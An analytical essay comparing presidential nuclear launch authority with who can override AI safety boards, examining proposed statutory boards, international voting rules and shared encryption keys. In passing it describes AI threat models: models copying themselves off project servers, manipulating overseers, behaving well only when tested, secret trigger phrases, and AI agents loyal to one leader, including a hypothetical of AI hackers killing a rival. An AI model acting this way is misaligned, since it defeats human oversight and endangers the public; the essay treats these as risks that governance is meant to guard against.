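Writers on AI often compare it with nuclear weapons, but few have compared an AI project leader's power with a president's sole authority to launch them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly draw lessons from the Manhattan Project and Cold War deterrence for AI that would surpass humans in every field. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, discuss the analogy generally. Proposals to regulate AI tend to borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the comparison exaggerates how well countries could stop models from spreading.

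At least two sources draw on nuclear launch authority when discussing AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the government should lead the development of very powerful AI. He wrote that "you can't have random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". *Nuclear Launch Authority*, an unsigned page on the Delegation Risk Framework website, applies lessons from the nuclear launch system to shutting down AI. It advises designers to decide first whether it is worse to stop a harmless system or to miss a dangerous one. The probabilities it gives for nuclear accidents are guesses. Neither source discusses whether the person who holds the authority could overrule the people who judge safety.

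### Time to decide

A president under missile attack has less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch, which is the main modern argument for letting him decide alone. AI projects seldom face such a short deadline. In August 2026, 25 days passed between OpenAI's first public doubts about Astra and its finding that the model's safeguards were sufficient, which was enough time to consult almost anyone.

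Aschenbrenner expects AI that can do AI research to speed up progress so much that the situation changes every week. In his example, a project's safety tests have started giving ambiguous results, and its leaders are considering a three-month delay to the next training run. Then they learn that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for such a crisis, and that handling it would be more like fighting a war.

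He may be right that the choice would be agonising, but the leaders would not have to make it in minutes. A safety panel that took two days to consider a three-month delay would use up about 2 per cent of the time at stake. The race would put pressure on the panel to give the answer the leader wanted, but he would still have time to consult it. Forethought argued in 2024 that a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China might find a pause politically harder, even with a larger lead.

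The nearest counterpart to a missile warning would be a cyberattack by a rival's AI that only an unapproved model could stop. A leader might then have good reason to switch the model on within the hour. But he could also claim such an emergency when there was none, and people would have to argue about whether it was real, just as they might argue about what counts as "conditions of enemy attack".

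An emergency halt, such as the one OpenAI needed during the Hugging Face attack, depends on fast reporting. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the reporting delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Launch procedures are therefore a reasonable model for an emergency halt, but they do little to justify a leader deciding alone to proceed.

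### What a leader can undo

Nobody can recall a missile. How much a director can take back depends on what the project has already done with the model.

| Decision | What the director can still do afterwards | What he cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Pause it or delete the model | A theft or escape that has already happened |
| Use the model inside the project | Switch it off | Actions it has already taken |
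| Offer it to customers online | Withdraw access, as Anthropic did in June 2026 | Harm that users have already done |
| Publish its weights | Stop offering the download | Copies that other people already have |

Publishing a model's weights is the decision most like a launch. A project can pause a training run, but Hastings-Woodhouse describes ways a pause could come too late. A sufficiently powerful model might copy itself off the project's computers before training finished, or manipulate the people overseeing it. She expects that losing control of AI more powerful than humans would be irreversible.

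If she is right, a project could undo most overrides but not all of them, and the director would not know in advance whether the one he was ordering could be undone. Launch officers know exactly when a missile launch becomes irreversible, whereas an AI project might find out only after it had taken an irreversible step. In this respect a decision to train a very powerful model could be harder to handle than a launch, even though most training runs are much easier to reverse.

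A halt is usually easier to undo. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August and then restarted it. But some leaders may believe that the first project to build very powerful AI will gain lasting control over everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that such a project would become a world government in practice, though it calls this speculative. A leader who believed this would consider losing the race as final as losing control of a model, and would not be reassured that a pause was temporary.

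### One order or many

No president since Truman has used nuclear weapons, whereas an AI project has to decide repeatedly whether to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff report on risks at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. They would also report after each set increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power.

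The size of that increase greatly affects how often a company must test. Among the company frameworks she compared in 2025, OpenAI's called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

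The nuclear comparison is poor for repeated decisions, because the launch system exists for an order that everyone hopes will never come. Over many decisions, even a small chance of error each time becomes a large chance of at least one error, but people can also learn from earlier decisions. If a director overrode the safety authority on a fairly weak model and the authority turned out to be right, the board and the staff would know this before the next decision. Nuclear commanders have no comparable record to learn from. But an override that did no harm would make the next one easier to justify, even if the project had only been lucky.

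### Noninterference in 1945

Today, no American nuclear weapon is supposed to be used unless the president orders it. An AI project already under way may be more like the atomic bombing campaign of August 1945, which was set to continue unless the president stopped it.

Groves and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, briefed Truman on the bomb on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president. Knight-Boyle points out that the briefing left him little to decide. In his memo, Groves first promised a weapon that should help to win the war sooner and save American lives, and later wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Stimson and Marshall approved the strike order in July. Truman was aboard the cruiser *Augusta* on 6 August when he received a message that the bomb had fallen on Hiroshima and that the air force had orders to "continue operations as planned unless otherwise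 instructed".

Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference". In the same part of his memoir, which the blog Isegoria reproduces, he wrote that such decisions "must always be made by only one man". By Groves's own account, then, Truman had sole authority over the decision but did little deciding himself.

Truman insisted in his memoir that the final decision had been his, but Wellerstein argues that he took no part in the decision to use the bomb (*The Most Awful Responsibility*, Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, 2025). Truman's one real choice beforehand was to support Stimson in keeping Kyoto off the target list. Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman* says he probably thought he was choosing between a city and a military base. He learned on 8 August that Hiroshima was a city, and he had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki. According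 to the American Institute of Physics, these surprises gave him a deep aversion to the weapons and led him to insist on strong presidential control. Truman still bears responsibility, since he could have stopped the bombings, as Knight-Boyle notes.

The director of an AI project could override its safety authority without giving an order. If the safety panel advises stopping a half-finished training run that continues by default, the director can let it continue by not replying. Engineers would have no order to refuse, and there might be no record that the director had decided anything. A president who wants to launch must call the war room, where officers can ask him why.

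Some steps in an AI project require someone to act. For a very large training run, a manager has to reserve the computers and approve the cost. But a project can keep using a model internally, or let its agents carry on with an experiment, without any new decision. OpenAI's staff did this in June 2026 when they advised that the cybersecurity evaluation did not have to stop. For cases like these, the bombing campaign of 1945 is a much better comparison than the modern launch procedure.

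### Whose help a leader needs

A launch order passes through people who could refuse it, although the system makes refusal difficult and often ineffective. At present, the director of an AI project also needs other people's help to ignore a safety finding. Engineers have to start the training run and keep it going, and if enough of them refused together, they could probably stop it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this constraint. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate. AI systems that replaced those people could be loyal to one person, openly or because someone had secretly trained them to be. The leaders of an AI project might also have access to abilities that nobody else could match. The paper is about seizing control of a whole country, but a director who wanted to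 override a safety panel would need far less, only enough AI engineers to do the work his human engineers had refused.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical military example set in 2032. A president's AI advisers can pass her orders directly to the armed forces, so that she stays in command if she can't reach the defence secretary. She uses this channel to order a team of AI hackers to kill her election rival, and they steer his self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. The example shows a real problem with building a command system for speed, since the fastest route may bypass everyone who would object.

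O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) call such systems "AI henchmen" in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. Fear of prison, which an AI lacks, is part of why a human subordinate may refuse an illegal order, even if the president who gave it is immune from prosecution.

This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument for trusting the government's chain of command. One safeguard he mentions is that generals refuse illegal orders, but he also expects billions of AI agents to be in charge of the economy and the military before long. The safeguard would last only if the agents refused such orders too.

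In principle, AI systems could refuse more effectively than people do. If each of the ten launch officers in a missile squadron had an independent one-in-ten chance of refusing, the squadron would still launch about 99.4 per cent of the time. If copies of one AI model held all ten posts, always made the same choice, and had the same one-in-ten chance of refusing, they would stop the launch 10 per cent of the time. But whoever controlled the model's training could remove the refusal from every copy at once. A leader with that control would depend less on other people than a president ordering a launch does now.

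### What developers tell their models to refuse

Anthropic has published a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave. It lists an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of people, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the worst outcomes. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage from the constitution that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

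The constitution also says that if someone at Anthropic tries to bypass the official process for deciding how to train or use Claude, Claude should stop treating that person's instructions as legitimate. This might hinder an executive who secretly started a training run, but it would do little to stop an override that the rules allow. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a model against their experts' advice, they would be following the official process. Claude's check on them would then be similar to authentication, since it would depend mainly on whether the order came through the proper channel.

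Claude may still refuse to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent, as a conscientious objector. But Anthropic wants it to lean strongly towards conventional behaviour, partly because it often lacks context and people may try to deceive it. An order to start a dangerous training run might look like any other engineering task, and a director could falsely claim that the safety panel had approved it. Anthropic also tells Claude not to lie, sabotage work or escape to stop its legitimate overseers from pausing it. A safety authority would therefore benefit from Claude's freedom to refuse to help a project proceed, without having to face resistance from Claude when it orders a halt.

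OpenAI's instructions leave its models less room to object. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, aims partly to prevent serious harm, and O'Keefe et al. quote a rule in it against illegal activity. But *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that models should not pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. They should instead obey a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and any relevant instructions from the company, outside developers and users. Otherwise, OpenAI argues, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) gives models more scope for judgement where instructions don't settle what to do, but keeps faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

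An OpenAI model that followed these rules would have little reason to resist if Altman overruled the Safety Advisory Group, because the company's framework entitles him to. If a model did refuse, its developer could retrain it, which would be much easier than dismissing an official, who might resign in public or warn Congress.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund AI agents for government work only if tests show that the agents obey the law. They acknowledge that such tests could miss a secret phrase that switches off the restriction, or a model that behaves well only when watched. They also leave open whether the requirement would interfere with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the agents had to follow the president's reading of the law, as agency staff already do, they would refuse only what he considered illegal. Even if they didn't,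 they might still carry out a reckless decision to proceed, because it might be lawful on anyone's reading.

### Who is entitled to accept the risk

An elected leader may sometimes be right to overrule safety experts. Pausing a national AI project might prevent a disaster, but it might also let a hostile country get ahead or delay a cure for a disease. Specialists can estimate the chance that a model will escape control, but they have no special right to decide how much of that risk the public should accept for other benefits. Voters can remove a president who chooses badly, but most would not know who sat on the safety panel. Sole authority began when Truman, an elected leader, overruled professionals and stopped the atomic bombing.

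Aschenbrenner makes a related argument against leaving the decision to AI companies. Democracies have decided that elected governments should control the armed forces, and he expects very powerful AI to be the most powerful weapon of all. He writes that courts, laws and constitutions have restrained governments for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

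Forethought agrees that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power. It argues that by default, a privately built AI would serve either the chief executive or the company's governance structure. In the second case, the chief executive might still outwit the board or ignore it. Even if he didn't, power would lie with the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society.

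These are good reasons to let a political sponsor overrule a company's director, but not to let the director overrule his own safety authority, because neither the director nor the safety authority was elected.

Defenders of an independent safety authority can reply that winning an election does not make a model safe. A president might have a mandate to accept a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but not to declare that a 10 per cent risk is really 1 per cent. Elected leaders could therefore set the limit on acceptable risk, while the safety authority decided whether a particular model was within it. A president who wanted to proceed with a model over the limit would have to raise the limit, which is more honest than pressing the experts to change their findings.

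This division of labour is sensible, but it would not settle every dispute. Test results can be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6, though that does not make the president a better judge of them. A very cautious panel could also impose its own view of acceptable risk by demanding evidence that no test can provide. The panel could address this by publishing its estimate of the risk with its decision, so that people could see whether the president disagreed with the estimate or accepted a higher risk.

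Elections are also an imperfect check on a decision to overrule the safety authority. Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the world's population, and an AI that escaped control could endanger everyone else too. A nuclear war could do the same, but voters would know it had happened, whereas a secret AI project could hide an override for years.

Control of very powerful AI could also help a leader avoid being voted out. Nuclear weapons are of little use to a president against his domestic opponents, but AI agents could be much more useful, for instance by choosing which opponents to audit for tax, an example from O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan. Forethought asked in 2024 what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. The democratic argument for letting a president override a safety authority assumes that voters can still remove him afterwards,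 so it is weakest when the model could help him stay in power.

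## Approval rules that a leader could not override alone

A safety authority is hardest to override when the project needs its approval by law and cannot physically proceed without it. Hastings-Woodhouse has designed a board with that legal power for an AI project run by the US government. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes voting rules for a project run by several countries, and would back them up with encryption keys those countries share.

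### A board that has to approve each step

In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to allow or forbid the project's most dangerous steps. The board would decide whether the project could train a large model at a new level of computing power, and what kinds of research the project's staff could do with the finished model. Board members would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors.

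The board would vote on each model before training began, after the main phase of training, before the project used the model internally, and whenever engineers wanted to give it access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the engineers would have to present a safety case, including a plan for dangers that might appear later. If they couldn't make the case, the project would stop there, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

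| Decision | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Stop a training run at once | Any member of the technical staff, or the president |
| Keep it stopped for longer | Increasingly senior staff, and finally the board |
| Change the tests or the reporting rules | A simple majority of the board |
| Pass a checkpoint, or resume training after a pause | A supermajority of the board |

Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how large the supermajority should be. On a five-member board, a two-thirds rule would require four votes, so any two members could block a decision to proceed.

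An engineer who wanted to stop a run would contact a senior colleague on duty, whose only task would be to carry out the request. The duty would rotate, and whoever held it would stay away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If they found the threat credible, the board and a senior government official would hear about it a few hours later. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production line pull a cable to stop the line.

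The president could halt a run for reasons the engineers might not know about, such as a crisis with a country alarmed by the project's progress. He would have sole authority to stop the run but could not restart it alone. In August 1945, by contrast, Truman stopped the atomic bombing and kept the power to resume it.

The main reason to make stopping easier than proceeding is that a project can usually make up for a needless pause, but might never regain control of a model that has escaped. Tests may also mislead the board, because a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well until the test is over, or hide what it can do. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that an organisation built to make progress will tend to favour the people who are least worried about the risk. A supermajority rule would partly correct for this, because a bare majority of optimists could not outvote the rest.

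She wants the board to judge only whether a step is technically safe. Other officials would decide how to use the model and whether to negotiate with a rival after a pause. But she concedes that "there is not a bright line" between safety and strategy. Board members who fear that China is catching up may accept more risk without realizing it. If the project wanted to use a model for intelligence forecasts, the board could test how often it made things up, but not how an adversary would react to the forecasts.

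The concession could let a president override the board by claiming that a decision he disliked was really about strategy and therefore his to make. The law could reduce this problem by requiring the board's approval for specific listed acts, such as resuming a run, whatever the reason for them.

### Advice for weapons plants, binding rules for reactors

Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the method of choosing members from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. She does not copy the facilities board's powers, because the department can reject its advice.

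The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out how the energy secretary must respond to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The secretary must answer a published recommendation within 45 days, or 90 with an extension. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board can repeat or revise it. The secretary then makes the final decision, publishes the reasons and reports to Congress. The law lifts the duty to publish when the information is classified. If the danger is imminent or severe, the president decides instead of the secretary. The board therefore has no final say, even over the worst dangers.

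A recent dispute shows how much this procedure can achieve. In February 2020 the facilities board warned that planned changes to the department's nuclear safety regulations would weaken them. The department accepted only part of the recommendation and issued the new regulations that October. The board repeated its advice in a revised form in June 2021. The Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy’s Final Decision* (2021) records that the secretary, Jennifer Granholm, accepted it that September, more than 18 months after the first warning, but promised only to study the matter. She still considered the regulations adequate, and wrote that the department "cannot commit to a specific outcome" if it revised them again. She had a legal reason not to commit, since an agency isn't supposed to settle the result of a rule change before the public has commented.

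In January 2024 the facilities board reported that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analysed certain accidents that could happen while moving radioactive material, such as a vehicle going off a cliff. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, the board's inspectors work at five sites and publish weekly reports on what they see.

But the facilities board has lacked a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act, since its chair left in January 2025. Another member's term ended that October, leaving only one member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). GAO reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would be unable to issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. The board's staff have continued working, and *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety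 Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) notes that the departing member gave them authority to demand reports from the department.

The department has also withheld information, although the law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access". In the summer of 2026 the board's chair told Congress that the department had refused to hand over unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026). In November the Arms Control Association complained that the White House had still not nominated enough members (*The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight*, 2026).

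Neither of the last two members to leave was dismissed. A president can disable a board by leaving seats empty, and Senate Democrats (2026) listed several other agencies where Donald Trump had not filled posts. Some of these vacancies are due to ordinary slowness, however. The facilities board also lacked a quorum for nine months under Joe Biden, and it has not had all five members since 2017.

The weapons sites have kept operating while the facilities board has been short of members. An AI project that needed its board's approval would have to wait until the board had enough members to act, so its sponsor would have a strong reason to fill the seats.

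This works only if Congress writes the voting rule carefully. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) examined 76 federal commissions and found that almost half had no quorum or voting rules in their founding statutes. Under the traditional default, a majority of members is a quorum and a majority of those present can decide. On a five-member AI board, two people could approve a training run if only three attended. Some commissions have dealt with vacancies by letting a single remaining member act for the commission. That may be sensible for an agency that handles routine claims, but it would leave an AI board's decisions to one appointee whom the president could choose.

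Hastings-Woodhouse finds a closer precedent for the board's powers in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules bind the companies that run reactors. The commission also uses numerical limits. A reactor's designer must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, but there is no agreed way to calculate the chance that an AI model will escape.

An AI board would need more independence than either body has. The commission mostly regulates private companies, and Congress created only an advisory body for the dangerous plants that the government ran itself. In a 2026 report to Congress, the Department of Energy still describes itself as "regulator and owner" of the weapons sites. A regulator with binding powers can still face political pressure. In June 2026 the commission's chair, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy but also said that regulators had to license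 reactors faster because demand for power was rising (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). The president had already dismissed one commissioner.

### Votes in an international project

A president would find it harder to replace officials who answer to other governments. Forethought suggests a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated by investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries that agreed not to train their own frontier models, and sell the remaining 23 per cent to other countries and companies, though companies could not vote.

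Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision, but it would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for two-thirds of the founders to agree. Without it, the United States would need only another 14.7 per cent of the votes, which the other founders could just about supply. It might need no other votes if only the shares already issued counted, because it would start with 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is slightly more than two-thirds. The same would happen if companies bought all the shares on sale, because those shares would carry no votes. Forethought probably doesn't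 intend this, since it describes the American share as 52 per cent of the votes, but a real treaty would have to rule it out.

Resuming a paused training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could order it alone unless the project's safety policy forbade it. Because that policy would need two-thirds of the votes, the other members would have their best chance to limit American power over training when negotiating the policy.

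Forethought gives the United States this much power because it thinks the country would not join otherwise. The plan, which Forethought presents as tentative, seems better at preventing one country from taking over the project than at preventing a reckless training run. Government representatives would cast the votes, and if they all feared the same rival, they might all approve such a run.

### Locks that need several keys

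Votes and laws stop a project only if its staff obey them. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting each model's weights, if technically feasible, and dividing the means of unlocking them among the nine founding countries, so that at least six would have to cooperate. The project would spread its data centres across the founders' territory, with half in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centres down. As in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, stopping would take far fewer people than proceeding.

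Cryptographers have known how to divide a key like this since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method. To let any two of several people recover a secret number, the method uses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can use their points to draw the line and find the number, but one point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. To require six holders out of nine, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Any four founders could then keep a model locked by refusing to use their pieces, but if four lost their pieces, nobody could ever unlock it.

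A similar lock could control computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that would work only with a valid licence, and others that would not connect to large clusters. She wants them mainly for checking treaty compliance, but a safety board could use them too, by issuing licences that expire after a set amount of computation. In 2025 she cited one estimate that such chips would take several years to develop and deploy, and another that good prototypes of a more flexible version were about 18 months away.

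Shared keys have several limits. Computers need usable weights to train or run a model, so unless special hardware kept the weights sealed, whoever ran the data centre could copy them after the first approved use. The keys would not stop a leader from training a new model on unlicensed chips. A government could also disconnect the shutdown switches in data centres on its own soil. Finally, the keyholders can judge only the information they are given, so they might unlock a dangerous model in good faith if the safety case were false.

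### One order under four designs

Suppose an engineer halts a training run because the model has been probing the network for a way out. The safety staff cannot rule out an escape. The director thinks a rival is close behind and orders the run to resume.

If the project has only an advisory panel, its leader can read the panel's objections and restart the run the same day, without replacing anyone or changing any rule. A law like the one for weapons sites would make the leader publish reasons for doing so, but the details of an AI project would probably be secret, so the public might never see those reasons.

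If the director needs a safety officer's signature to restart a training run, but also appoints that officer, he can dismiss the officer and ask the deputy. Betts and Waxman's plan for nuclear orders has the same weakness. He might prefer to change the policy. If it forbids training a model that has "attempted" to escape, he could amend it to cover only a model that has succeeded, and the officer could then truthfully certify that the run complied. He might also avoid needing a signature by relabelling the run as a diagnostic test. The officer could still resign and warn others, but the run would already have restarted.

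A statutory board would be much harder to override. Suppose it votes three to two to resume the run, one vote short of the four required. The director cannot dismiss the two opponents or change the board's risk limits. He could ask the president to remove them, which the president probably has the power to do after the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2026. The three remaining members could then approve the run at once if the law required two-thirds of serving members, but if it required four votes, the project would have to wait for the Senate to confirm a new member. The last two members of the facilities board each waited more than a year to be confirmed, though a president whose party controlled the Senate might fill a seat faster.

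The director could also keep the dispute away from the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to settle safety concerns at a lower level where they can, and the board to decide the rest. A director might pressure the compliance team into declaring the alarm resolved within hours. This may be the weakest point in her plan, and Congress could strengthen it by letting the engineer who raised the alarm appeal directly to the board.

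The director could use relabelling to avoid review here too, because the board would mainly supervise the largest training runs. Suppose the law required approval for any run above 100 units of computation, and a model had been trained in a run that used 70. The director could continue training the saved model in three "experiments" of 15 units each. The model would then have received 115 units of training, although no single run had crossed the limit. To prevent this, the law would have to count all the computation used to train a model, including the computation used for any earlier model it was built from.

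If all this failed, the president could announce that a rival was about to attack and claim the power, as commander in chief, to restart the run. Hastings-Woodhouse would put intelligence about rivals in a separate body from the teams that build the models, so that the builders couldn't exaggerate a threat to justify going faster. That would make a false emergency easier to expose. But the engineers would still control the computers, and if they believed the president, they would restart the run long before a court could rule.

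With shared keys, the engineers could not resume the run even if they wanted to, because the project would have locked the saved model when the run stopped and the chips would need a new licence. Splitting the run into small experiments would no longer help, since each would need the same keys. The director would have to deceive the keyholders, perhaps by asking them to unlock the model for a safety test and then copying it.

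The president could still replace the board's members, and if each new member received a piece of the key, he would eventually have enough willing holders. Giving some pieces to holders outside his control, such as allied governments, would help. A claimed emergency would be most dangerous if the system had a backup key, because whoever kept it could come under pressure to use it. Without a backup, the director's remaining option would be to retrain the model from scratch on other computers. This could take months, and many people would have to know about it.

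### What the safeguards would cost

These rules would stop some projects that ought to go ahead. If no more than three of five members can belong to one party, four votes always require someone from outside it. This makes it harder for a president to fill the board with loyalists, but it also lets a minority hold up the project for partisan reasons. Members may also fail to get along. According to GAO, assessments of the facilities board in 2018 traced many of its problems to a divisive and dysfunctional relationship among its members. A quarrel on an AI board could stop the whole project, rather than just waste good advice as it would on an advisory board. Letting the project proceed if the board missed a deadline would remove the deadlock, but a director could then get the project through by encouraging the board to deadlock.

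The rules are more certain to cause delay than deadlock. Hastings-Woodhouse believes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models far more advanced than those of 2025, so her rules would probably force the project to pause. She accepts this, and wants the government to prepare by developing ways to verify an international agreement. Under her plan, a paused project would tell China and offer evidence of the danger. The plan is much less attractive to anyone who thinks China would carry on anyway, and a president who thought so would be under great pressure to override the board.

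Letting any technical employee stop a run also invites false alarms. Suppose a project has 500 technical staff and each raises one false alarm every two years. If each of the resulting 250 alarms a year stopped training for an hour, the project would lose about 3 per cent of its training time. This loss seems tolerable. But Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that engineers present a safety case to the board before they resume training, and if that applied to every brief halt, the project would hardly run at all. The board should probably become involved only when a halt lasts longer than a few hours or someone disputes the decision to end it.

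A spy or an employee who opposed the project could raise false alarms on purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for any halt of more than an hour would limit the damage. She also considers letting employees only request a halt, with the compliance or risk-monitoring team quickly reviewing each request. This would make sabotage harder, but the review might take too long if a model could escape within minutes. She calls such a fast escape speculative, though she doesn't think anyone has ruled it out.

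The board might become too powerful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees 54 power plants, and if it refuses one a licence, the others keep running. An AI board could stop the country's only advanced project, and the votes of two members might be enough to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to restrict this power by giving the board no say over strategy, but she would also let it set the limits on acceptable risk as well as apply them. If elected politicians set those limits instead, they could relax them to get a dangerous model approved, without replacing any board members.
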